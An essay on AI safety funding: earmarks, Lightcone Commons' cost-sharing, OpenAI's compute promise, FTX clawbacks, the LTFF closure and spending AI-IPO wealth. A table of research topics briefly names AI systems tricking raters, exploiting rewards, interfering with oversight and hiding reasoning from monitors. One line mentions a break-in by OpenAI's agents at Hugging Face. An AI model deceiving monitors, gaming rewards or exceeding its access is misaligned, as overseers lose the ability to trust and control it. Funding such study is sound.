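| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 awards | AI safety research projects | $10 million for 27 projects | Some computing and access to models |
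| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Usually general support | $34.92 million in the 2025 round | Donors make the final decision |
| Thinking Machines | Safety research on open-weight models | Up to $50,000 | Credits for Tinker instead of cash |

Coefficient Giving doesn't explain in either of its calls what a grantee should do if its aims change, or whether the grantee can keep unspent money. It also states no limit on overheads for Project Tailwind. The grant agreements may cover all of this, but applicants can't compare the terms with another funder's before applying.

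The 10% limit on overheads in the 2025 call could leave a small organisation with the kind of shortfall described earlier, which general support would help to cover. Open Philanthropy offered to consider paying a university through its gift office if the university waives overheads on gifts. Universities usually attach fewer conditions to gifts than to sponsored research grants, so the limit could give the researcher more freedom.

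Credits are a very narrow earmark, though they don't constrain a team that had already planned to spend $50,000 on Tinker. For a team that would have spent nothing on Tinker, $50,000 of credits may be worth much less than the same amount in cash. Such a team might even choose its experiments to suit the credits, which might make the research worse, though it would be fine for Thinking Machines.

Project Tailwind's pre-seed grants have a purpose broad enough for founders to change their plans. Coefficient Giving usually structures them as research or planning grants and advises founders to use the time to talk to people already working on the problem. A founder may decide that starting a team inside an existing organisation makes more sense, and Coefficient Giving wants to hear about that too. Founders whose idea goes well can apply for a seed grant after three months.

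Funders can also earmark money before they know who will receive it. For its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its 12 evaluators into a Main Track, a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). A grant from a themed track can still be unrestricted for the organisation that receives it. The fund then published recommendations for other donors, beyond what Tallinn was going to pay for (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025).

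### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

In 2026, Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors share applications and grant evaluators. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion forum LessWrong, and helped build the software for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process. Each donor's money stays separate until the end of the round, unlike in a pooled fund, and the software calculates which grants each donor should fund.

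In the process described in Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), applicants explain their current work, how they would use the money and who is involved. Each evaluator then writes a funding order, which sets out how they would spend the money if they were the only funder. For example, an evaluator might fund only project Alpha until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar for Beta, and then fund both.

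Funders write funding orders too, but theirs can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder who trusts Alice's judgement most can give her money to allocate until her next recommendation looks no better than Bob's, then split the rest between them. A funder who trusts none of the evaluators can bring their own or choose projects directly. Habryka suggests about 10 hours for choosing evaluators and 50 for choosing projects.

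When two participants want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one wants to give the project more than the other does, they share the cost up to the lower amount, and the one who wants to give more pays the rest. The same rule applies to funders who choose the same evaluator.

Suppose one funder has $200,000 and another has $100,000, and both want Alpha to get $150,000. After that, the larger funder prefers Beta and the smaller one prefers Gamma. The table shows where their money goes in three situations.

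| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows what the other is giving | $250,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| The larger funder waits for the smaller one to give first | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| They split the cost of Alpha | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Without coordination, Alpha gets $100,000 more than either funder wanted. If the larger funder waits, the other pays for most of Alpha, and the larger funder has more left for Beta. The founders of Lightcone Commons argue that everyone in nonprofit funding therefore wants to give last. Splitting the cost removes the advantage of waiting.

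It doesn't remove every advantage. If the larger funder claimed to want only $50,000 for Alpha, it would pay about $33,000 instead of $100,000, and the smaller funder would spend its whole budget on Alpha. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is one of the platform's evaluators, admits in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system to some extent, but he thinks it would be obvious if they did.

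The example also shows how money moves between purposes on the platform. The larger funder put Alpha first, but because the smaller funder shares Alpha's cost, $50,000 that the larger funder would have spent on Alpha goes to Beta. To increase Alpha's total, the larger funder would have to want Alpha to receive more than $150,000 and pay the difference alone.

### What the funders give up

Funders on Lightcone Commons normally pay 5% on top of their grants, with 2% going to evaluators and 3% to the platform, though those giving large amounts can get a discount. Evaluators earn more when funders send more money through them. This rewards a good reputation, but it could also tempt an evaluator to recommend what the funders already like.

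A funder can restrict its own money however it likes but can't block anyone else's grants, so it may share a platform with donors who support work it thinks harmful. It also has to let the other funders see and respond to any change in its plans before the round closes. Once everyone has approved the final list, Habryka expects each funder to pay within two months and will bar any that doesn't from future rounds.

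Until then, a funder can leave, so the total is uncertain for applicants. In the tentative figures for the first round, Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other funders gave at least $10 million. The other contributions on Habryka's list totaled about $14.3 million, including about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund that is closing. Without Moskovitz, the other contributions would have fallen slightly short of Tallinn's condition, so his leaving could in principle have cost applicants about $15 million, including Tallinn's $10 million. The platform has since decided its first round of grants.

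Whether a grant is earmarked depends partly on how the recipient applied. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, an organisation can submit several applications, and different funders can pay for different ones. If the applications overlap, staff may merge them and let the organisation decide how to divide the money between its projects. Applicants can revise their proposals at any time before a decision, and Lightcone Commons encourages them to do so if their plans change. This doesn't settle what happens if plans change after the money arrives.

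According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, the nonprofit Ought sponsors an Epistemics Fund whose applications also go into the standard round. Applicants with an epistemics project can therefore be considered for both the earmarked money and the round's other funding.

The platform also lets a funder give a trusted person a budget for making grants immediately. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the first $10,000 of the award repays the person's budget and the project receives the other $40,000. Manifund, a platform for public grant-making, similarly uses "regrantors" who make their own decisions and can get money to a project within days, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. In both cases, the donor gives up control over which project to fund but can choose a different person to make grants next time.

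### A company's gift and a foundation's withdrawal

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it was giving $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. The gift was earmarked for the programme as a whole, and OpenAI had no say in which proposals the AI Security Institute and its partners would select. The money was to pay for more of the projects they had already vetted. This and other new contributions brought the fund to more than £27 million.

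This arrangement is useful for a donor with an obvious conflict of interest. A researcher who wants to show that OpenAI's safety methods don't work would be unwise to depend on OpenAI for each grant. Here, OpenAI can't reject the proposal, although the researcher may still worry about whether the company will contribute to the next round. The earmark also assures OpenAI that the institute will spend the money on alignment research and not, for example, on testing models for the government.

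Some of the gift may only have freed public money for other uses. But the institute was receiving more good proposals than it could fund, so most of the gift probably paid for extra research.

Good Ventures, the foundation set up by Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, restricted a much larger pool of money. It has long provided most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs. In June 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would stop funding a handful of areas that had accounted for less than 5% of its annual grants. These reportedly included research on whether AI systems could have morally important experiences, and some groups in the rationalist community, a network of people interested in reasoning and AI risk. Lightcone Infrastructure was among the organisations that lost access to this funding.

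Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer use this money for projects in those areas, however good they thought the projects were. Recipients in other areas could still get general support and spend it freely, so the restriction would not appear in their grant agreements, and anyone who counted only the restrictions in those agreements would miss it.

The harm from such a withdrawal depends on whether other donors can cover the gap. Suppose a pool of $80 million stops funding an area, while other donors have $20 million in unrestricted money. If all of them together would ideally spend $5 million on that area, the other donors can provide it and let the large pool pay for more of everything else. If the ideal sum is $30 million, the other donors can't provide enough even if they spend nothing elsewhere. The other donors also have to know about the gap and agree to fill it. A small area may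 have only one or two grant-makers who understand it, and losing them could do more harm than losing the money.

Partisan organisations and election candidates also can't take certain kinds of institutional money, for legal or political reasons. As the blog Astral Codex Ten points out, they therefore need small donors even when large foundations have plenty to give. Donors who can fund anything may do more good by concentrating on what the large pools can't support.

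Moskovitz contributed to Lightcone Commons although his foundation had stopped funding the organisation that ran it. Through the platform, he could choose evaluators and share costs with donors who had fewer restrictions, while controlling only his own grants. This may be easier for a donor who doesn't want responsibility for everything a shared fund supports.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

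An organisation can also earmark resources for one of its own teams. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by that point. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead the team.

People could read the promise in different ways. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and doubled it every year. If the team was to have 20 units at all times, its share would have fallen from 20% to 2.5% within three years. If the team was to spread 20 units of use over four years, its share would have been small from the beginning. Many people apparently heard a promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, a far more generous commitment than either.

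In May 2024, ten months into the four years, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team had never come close to receiving the promised 20%. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a figure for what the team received. Other staff continued to work on alignment, so some computing power still went to it, but nobody outside the company can compare the amount with the promise.

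No one outside OpenAI had an obvious way to enforce the promise. A donor who restricts a gift to a charity can complain to a regulator and may have a contract, but OpenAI had promised its own resources to its own employees. Its managers could change their minds, though its board could have overruled them. Sutskever lost his seat on that board in November 2023, after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. After that, the team's leaders could do little more than argue for the computing power or resign.

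A company could make such a promise credible by stating the amount in hours of use on a particular kind of chip, publishing what it delivered each quarter and letting an outsider check the figures. It could also give an independent institute credits that the company had no right to cancel. As is usual with credits, the institute couldn't exchange them for staff if it needed people more than computers.

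### A government programme that changed its plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research through programme directors who have wide freedom over their budgets. Its Safeguarded AI programme had £59 million and a detailed plan for researchers to develop mathematical descriptions of what counts as safe in settings such as an electricity grid. An AI system would then have to prove that its proposed actions fitted the description before anyone relied on them.

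The plan included £18 million for one organisation to develop the machine learning side of this. ARIA appears to have dropped that part in 2025 and moved the programme's emphasis to the mathematical tools, apparently because general-purpose AI models were improving so quickly that a specially built system looked less necessary.

If so, this is a fairly clear case of AI progress overtaking a funder's plan, and of a broad earmark working. The money stayed within Safeguarded AI while the director changed how to pursue its aim, much as ARPA-E's managers do when they rewrite an energy project. But the change would have hurt a team that had spent months preparing to run the new organisation.

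### Whether fast AI progress makes plans obsolete

The argument for flexible money in AI safety usually starts from the speed of the field. In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered project grants of up to two years and told applicants that the year might bring several record-breaking AI systems, each a few weeks or months apart. A team with one of these grants would probably have seen many new models before it finished, and some of its experiments would have been on models that hardly anyone still used.

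A new model doesn't necessarily make a research question obsolete, though. In August 2026, 16 months after Open Philanthropy's main deadline, Thinking Machines published its own list of promising research. Several of the topics were close to those in the earlier call:

| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Thinking Machines, 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems that trick human raters into giving them high scores | AI systems that exploit flaws in their rewards or interfere with oversight |
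| Hidden meanings in the reasoning that a model writes out | Strategies for deceiving people or programs that monitor this reasoning |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data, and safeguards that survive later changes to the model |

Thinking Machines also asked why training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. A 2025 paper had made this problem prominent, and it wasn't one of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas. A team with a strict grant for one of those areas might have had to ignore it. The comparison isn't a strong test, because the two funders have different interests and Thinking Machines particularly wanted research on open-weight models, but it suggests that a broad question can outlast several generations of models. For example, a project to find out when models hide their reasoning probably won't become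 outdated within months, as a test of one particular model may.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, announced in January 2024 that it was making policy and public communication its priorities. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, said MIRI now thought technical alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI had relied largely on general support, so it could change direction without asking a project funder's permission. If a funder had earmarked most of its income for mathematical research, MIRI would have had to negotiate the change or return money.

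A donor who supported MIRI for its mathematics might reasonably have preferred the restriction. Unrestricted money let MIRI act on its new beliefs, but the change doesn't show whether the new work was better than the old. MIRI made the change partly because of the speed of AI progress and partly because it had become pessimistic about its own research.

Coefficient Giving now has a team that plans for the possibility that very advanced AI will arrive soon, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an AI safety institute. Faster decisions reduce the chance that a plan goes out of date before the work begins, but they don't help a team that needs to change its plan halfway through unless the funder answers that request just as quickly.

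These cases support flexibility, but they are few, and organisations are more likely to announce a dramatic change than a plan that went well. The Japanese survey also found that changes of plan are common in science generally. Showing that AI safety is unusual would require data from a funder on how many of its grantees asked to change their aims, and whether new AI systems were the reason. No major AI safety funder seems to have published this.

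For now, the argument is strongest against narrow earmarks that specify a model or a method. It is much weaker against earmarks for a subject such as interpretability, because the team can replace an outdated experiment and the funder can still be confident that the money won't go to a completely different kind of work.

### Choosing grants without a scoring rubric

A funder that lets grantees change their plans has to rely more on its judgement of the people it funds. Some critics object that AI safety grant-makers make these judgements without written scoring rubrics that list what to assess and how much weight to give each factor. Rejected applicants may therefore be unable to tell whether the evaluators thought the idea was weak, doubted the team or ran out of time. The objection is especially serious in a small field where several evaluators also run organisations that depend on donations.

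Lightcone Commons staff give every application several ratings of one to five stars, and evaluators can then work however they like. Evaluators don't have to use a rubric or explain their funding orders, although Habryka strongly encourages them to explain the orders, and funders may send less money through evaluators who give no reasons.

*Effective Altruism Grants project update* describes a funding round with 722 applications. Three staff members rejected 413 of them straight away, then scored the rest on track record, values and plans. They weighted each category by how well they thought it predicted success and ranked applicants by the total. Scoring made the later decisions easier to check, but it didn't cover the initial rejections, and the weights were still a matter of judgement.

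At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators have to write notes and estimate how the value of an additional dollar to each project falls as the project receives more money. Habryka had believed that the fund also required a rubric, but a commenter who works on the process said he was probably thinking of an optional checklist of seven features, which an AI tool uses to suggest improvements to evaluators' notes. Evaluators therefore have to document their evaluations but can decide for themselves what makes a project valuable.

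In response to the case for rubrics, Habryka argues that evaluators should have more freedom in how they assess grants. Lightcone Commons adds that there are very few reliable signs of a good grant, and even fewer that applicants can't fake. If a funder announced that it gave 30% of the marks for published papers, it might get applicants with many weak papers. A rubric could also penalise an unusual project that its writers hadn't anticipated. These concerns are reasonable, but a funder could keep its rubric private until after the round, or include a score for originality.

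Lack of time may be a bigger problem than lack of a rubric. Mowshowitz reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had over 200 applications left after a first filter. Evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round, or at most about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent longer, sometimes several times longer in past rounds, and still felt short of time. He agreed with specific criticisms in another writer's post about the process, though his overall view of it was positive.

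Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their areas so they can read the rest properly, but a project that doesn't fit anyone's interests may get little attention after the first screening. One commenter asked Habryka whether his staff's criteria would influence which projects the evaluators noticed. With a few hundred applications and limited time, a one-star rating at the start could easily matter more than any rubric used later.

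The number of people who can judge AI safety work may not grow as fast as the money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that only a tiny number of advisers can identify and check the opportunities. General support could save these advisers some work, because they wouldn't have to approve every change to a project. But if they also make the first decision quickly and without written criteria, a donor can later check very little except what the organisation achieved.

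Habryka hopes donors will use those achievements, and he encourages funders to give larger budgets to people whose past grants turned out well. This rewards good judgement without forcing everyone to use the same criteria. However, it works slowly, and evaluators have to write down what they expected. Otherwise, someone who funded ten projects for poor reasons and got lucky with one could look like an excellent judge of research.

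## Deadlines, short grants and returned money in AI safety

A grant-maker who isn't sure about an applicant can limit the cost of a mistake by making the grant short. The Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund for AI safety and other work on humanity's long-term future, started in 2017 and announced in 2026 that it was closing. It often paid individuals a stipend for a few months, after which they could apply again. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023 in *April 2023*, a report to the fund's donors. The average grant was about $37,000.

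### Grants for a few months

Funders used some of these grants to test the people as much as their project. In February 2022, three engineers received $200,000 for four months to build Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, recommended the grant mainly because he wanted a strong software team to keep working on problems the fund cared about. By June 2023 he still thought well of the team but was less sure what the grant had achieved, and money had become scarcer. The fund had committed to only four months of funding, and the founders went on to run Manifold as a company.

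A trial can be much cheaper than that. A later report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) describes a $1,500 grant to Joshua Clymer, who needed to rent computing power for his first technical AI safety project. He found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks don't naturally follow them on hard ones, and published a paper and a benchmark. The fund's average grant could have paid for about 25 projects of this size.

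Short grants can also give a funder a track record to judge. Alexander Turner received three grants of about $30,000 each between 2020 and 2022. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated his later application, had never been very excited by Turner's research directions, but Turner kept producing more interesting results than Habryka expected. In 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for a full year. Turner also wrote and argued in public during those years, so Habryka might have learned much of this without the earlier grants.

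The fund saved money on another grantee who finished early. It had given Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards nine months of tuition for a master's degree at Stanford, from September 2023 to June 2024. He graduated in March and didn't need the whole sum. Zhang and colleagues don't give the amount left over, but it would have been about $13,600 if the cost was even across the three terms. The grant's end date doesn't explain why he finished early. A degree is also an unusually easy case for saving money because the cost stops when the student graduates, whereas a researcher who finishes an experiment early usually has another one in mind.

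Short grants mostly hurt people who want to continue their work. Half of applicants waited longer than the fund's median response time of 29 days, so a researcher who wants to avoid a gap in pay might apply two months before a six-month grant runs out. The researcher would then have only four months of work to describe in the application, compared with ten on a 12-month grant. If every renewal has an 80% chance of success, a researcher has a 51% chance of getting through two years without a rejection on six-month grants, compared with 80% on 12-month grants.

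Manso's model predicts that a researcher in this position will choose projects that produce something quickly. There seems to be no published survey asking the fund's grantees whether they did. Habryka, one of the fund's managers, worried about people who might apply because they expected little supervision and thought they could get away without much visible progress, which is a reason to check on grantees often. But he also said it was more important to reward work that proved him partly wrong than work whose effects he could already predict. The fund also gave Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, $121,575 for another year although he had released no new video in the previous year. It relied on his longer record, which a newcomer wouldn't have.

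Habryka thought self-employed researchers living on grants should get 20–40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. The managers also thought independent research was personally riskier than being a master's student, because a university offers more social support.

A researcher whose work was just as good could also lose a renewal because the fund was short of money. The fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022. If its ratings were consistent, the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. After spending about $1 million a month in spring 2023, it had $993,000 in reserve that July and put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met the higher standard. The standard peaked around September 2023 and returned to its early 2023 level by the following spring.

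Longer grants would have protected existing grantees from these changes, but would have left the fund with less for new applicants when money was tight. The fund did sometimes make longer grants, such as $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, to cover half of her stipend for two years, with MIRI paying the other half. She had received a similar grant in 2020.

### The freeze at the Future of Humanity Institute

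A recipient may be unable to spend its money if a larger institution controls its hiring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, and it was one of the first academic centres to study risks from advanced AI. In 2018 the university announced that Open Philanthropy was giving the institute £13.3 million.

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute, stopped it from hiring and raising funds. The institute's final report, by Anders Sandberg, describes how hard it had become to use grant money. His colleagues joked about a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

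In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024. Neither the final report nor the university's statement seems to give a figure for unspent money or explain what happened to it, so it is unclear whether donors' money was returned or lost.

The freeze stopped the institute from replacing people who left and from growing. The donors' terms may have played no part in this, since even an unrestricted gift can't pay for a researcher the university won't employ. Sandberg attributes the closure largely to friction between a fast-growing institute and a traditional faculty. The university said only that it had considered the best structures for its research. A donor could have avoided this problem by funding an independent nonprofit, but would have given up the university's reputation and students.

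### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the FTX Future Fund with colleagues in February 2022. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to AI safety and other causes. On 10 November its staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

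Recipients who were still waiting for their money lost it, so a promise of three years' support turned out to be no more secure than a promise of one. The loss also affected people who had never applied to FTX, because more projects were now competing for less money. Habryka considered whether the Long-Term Future Fund should pay much lower stipends so that it could withstand such shocks, even if it lost talented people. The fall in technology shares in 2022 had also contributed to the shortage by reducing what other large donors could give.

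Recipients who already had their money risked a clawback. US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover many gifts made in the two years before a bankruptcy, and sometimes earlier ones under state law. The estate has to show that the donor was insolvent at the time or meant to cheat creditors. A supplier who acted in good faith and charged a fair price has a defence, but a charity usually gives nothing in return for a gift, so its good faith may not be enough.

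The estate has about two years from the bankruptcy to sue. A research group that received money from FTX in March 2022 might therefore have had to wait until November 2024, 32 months after the gift, to be reasonably sure of keeping it.

Suppose the group received $600,000 and spent $400,000 of it on salaries before the collapse. With $300,000 from other donors, it now has $500,000 in cash. If the estate recovers the full gift, the group will be $100,000 short, and if they settle for half, it will have $200,000 left. It can't plan around the average of these outcomes because full repayment would force it to close. It may therefore stop hiring and hold on to other donors' money for two years, even if the estate never asks for repayment.

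A team can avoid losing an expiring grant by spending it quickly, but this doesn't protect the team from a clawback. In December 2022, FTX's new managers invited recipients to return money voluntarily and warned them that giving the same sum to another charity wouldn't remove FTX's claim.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, chose to return its $1.25 million grant. It said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, whatever the law required. Returning the grant also meant it no longer had to wait for the estate to decide. Other groups may have felt the same obligation but been unable to act on it, because they had already spent the money and had no donors to replace it.

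The FTX estate sued Lightcone Infrastructure for about $5 million, and Lightcone later agreed to return money in a settlement. By then it had also lost its funding from Good Ventures, so the settlement can't explain all of its financial trouble. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Long-Term Future Fund at the time, agreed in late 2023 to pay back about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

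### How the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund had about $3.7 million left when its managers decided to step down in 2026. According to the fund's announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), they set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and longtermist projects and about $0.9 million for the Transformative AI Fund, a successor led by Lowe Lundin. They planned to spend much of the $2.8 million through Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors split the cost of grants.

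The fund wasn't running out of money or facing an outside deadline. The manager who wrote the announcement gave several reasons for leaving, including more valuable things to do, the many other funders who had entered AI safety since 2017, and legal and reputational risk. Some of the grants he most wanted to make, such as those to individuals, companies or groups working near politics, took up a lot of time at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where the fund had moved. He had begun to adjust which grants he would consider to suit the Centre.

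The managers thought donors had trusted them personally to choose grants, so they kept the final decision over three quarters of the money, although Lundin could make recommendations. They also retired the fund's name so that donors could judge a new team on its own record instead of a reputation it hadn't earned.

They also said that the split would let them wind down without lowering their standard much. Suppose, hypothetically, that the managers have $3.7 million, want to finish in three months, and receive about $1 million a month in applications that meet their standard. They can spend $3 million well, but the remaining $0.7 million would have to go to weaker projects. If they instead give $0.9 million to a successor with no closing date, they can spend the other $2.8 million at their standard, and the successor can wait for better applications. Bringing in other applications through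 a shared platform also helps them avoid funding weaker projects.

The seed grant also let the successor make grants without raising money first. The successor plans to take applications from individuals at any time, as the old fund did. But it will fund only AI work, whereas the old fund could also support areas such as biosecurity, and had paid for research into the dangers of new biotechnology. A donor who gave mainly because of that wider scope might object to a quarter of the balance going to a narrower fund. The difference is smaller in practice, since the old fund had focused mostly on AI for several years.

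Sending money through Lightcone Commons created a conflict of interest, because Habryka both managed the fund and ran the platform. The platform waived its usual fees on the fund's contribution. A commenter approved of the waiver but pointed out that fees were the smaller problem. In such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers.

### How fast to spend money from AI companies

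By late 2026, many people in AI safety were preparing for much larger sums. The AI company Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at that price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' share donations with its own shares. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

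Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). According to *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, the likely total is nearer $50 billion, or about 8% of what Americans give now. AI safety would get only part of this, because many of the donors also care about global poverty, animal welfare and other causes.

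One argument for spending quickly is that money does more good while a field has less of it. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman wrote that he wished he had given more to the careers charity 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it, and didn't want to repeat the mistake. If a field's best projects are funded first and the value of an additional dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, a dollar given before spending quadruples does four times as much good as one given afterwards. Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, that its listing could take a long time, or that its employees might prefer other causes.

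He acted on the argument in 2025, when he and his wife drew on savings to give away 81% of their income, up from the half they had given since 2014 (*donating 80 while it still counts*, 2026). They believe there is a critical period for keeping the arrival of very powerful AI from being disastrous. Money spent now can also set up organisations that will use later money better.

Donors who wait may also never give. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press, in an article KSL published, that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes.

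The other side doubts that anyone can spend so much money well in a short time. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people make AI safety grants. At $1 billion a year, which Hazell expects the field to pass soon, each would have to place an average of $17–33 million. Hazell wants more people to do this work. The announcement of the Long-Term Future Fund's closure gives a partly different diagnosis. Its writer thought the main shortage was of people who notice neglected ideas and act on them, and doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop that ability. If he is right, hiring more grantmakers would speed up spending without finding many better projects.

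Rapid spending can also change who applies. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* describes worries from early 2022, when FTX money was arriving. One writer had heard of online groups forming to game grant applications, and cited a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions as a temptation. Short trial grants would limit such losses, but they take more of the evaluators' time per dollar.

In politics, the number of organisations matters as well as the speed of giving. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that Washington has only a handful of advocacy groups ready to use the money. If new donors all give to them, the spending could look like a narrow campaign and provoke a backlash that makes candidates avoid AI. He still wants donors to give, because he thinks well-spent money could influence the 2028 presidential race and the coming debates in Congress, but he wants them to build a wider range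 of groups before most of the money arrives. This is compatible with Kaufman's argument for early gifts, provided those gifts go to new organisations.

Donors might also keep some money because it may buy more research later. In a podcast summarised in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why donors might pay for work done by AI systems during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. If AI systems could do the same research for a third of the price in two years, waiting would be better on average unless there were more than a two-thirds chance that the research would come too late to be useful. Two years may well be too late for work that has to influence how companies build those systems, but it may be soon enough for research on how society should use very advanced AI.

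Share prices can favour either side. In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledges at about $37.8 billion. By the time the company listed, they were worth roughly three times as much. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. A fall of that size would reduce the founders' pledges from $112 billion to about $22 billion. One commenter quoted an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

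At 10%, the expected loss is 8% of the money, which is small compared with the other considerations. But if, as Chen suspects, Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI, existing funders would lose money at the same time. Stan makes a related point about Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, so independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that money might matter less after a crash, presumably because AI progress would have slowed, but research groups would still have to pay salaries.

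The risk of a crash is mainly a reason to sell shares early. A donor who sells in spring 2027 and moves the proceeds into safer investments removes most of that risk without having to choose any grants. The case for spending quickly must depend on the projects themselves, and it is strongest for those that will lose their value if they start late or that will help the field use money later.

Donors can also give quickly without making recipients spend quickly. The charities that received MacKenzie Scott's gifts mostly spread the spending over several years. A donor to AI safety could give several years of unrestricted money at once, which would save evaluators from repeating their work every six months and let the recipient wait for good uses. The recipient would need to have the money in its own account, because a promise of future payments backed by AI shares would leave it as exposed to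 a crash in those shares as the donor.
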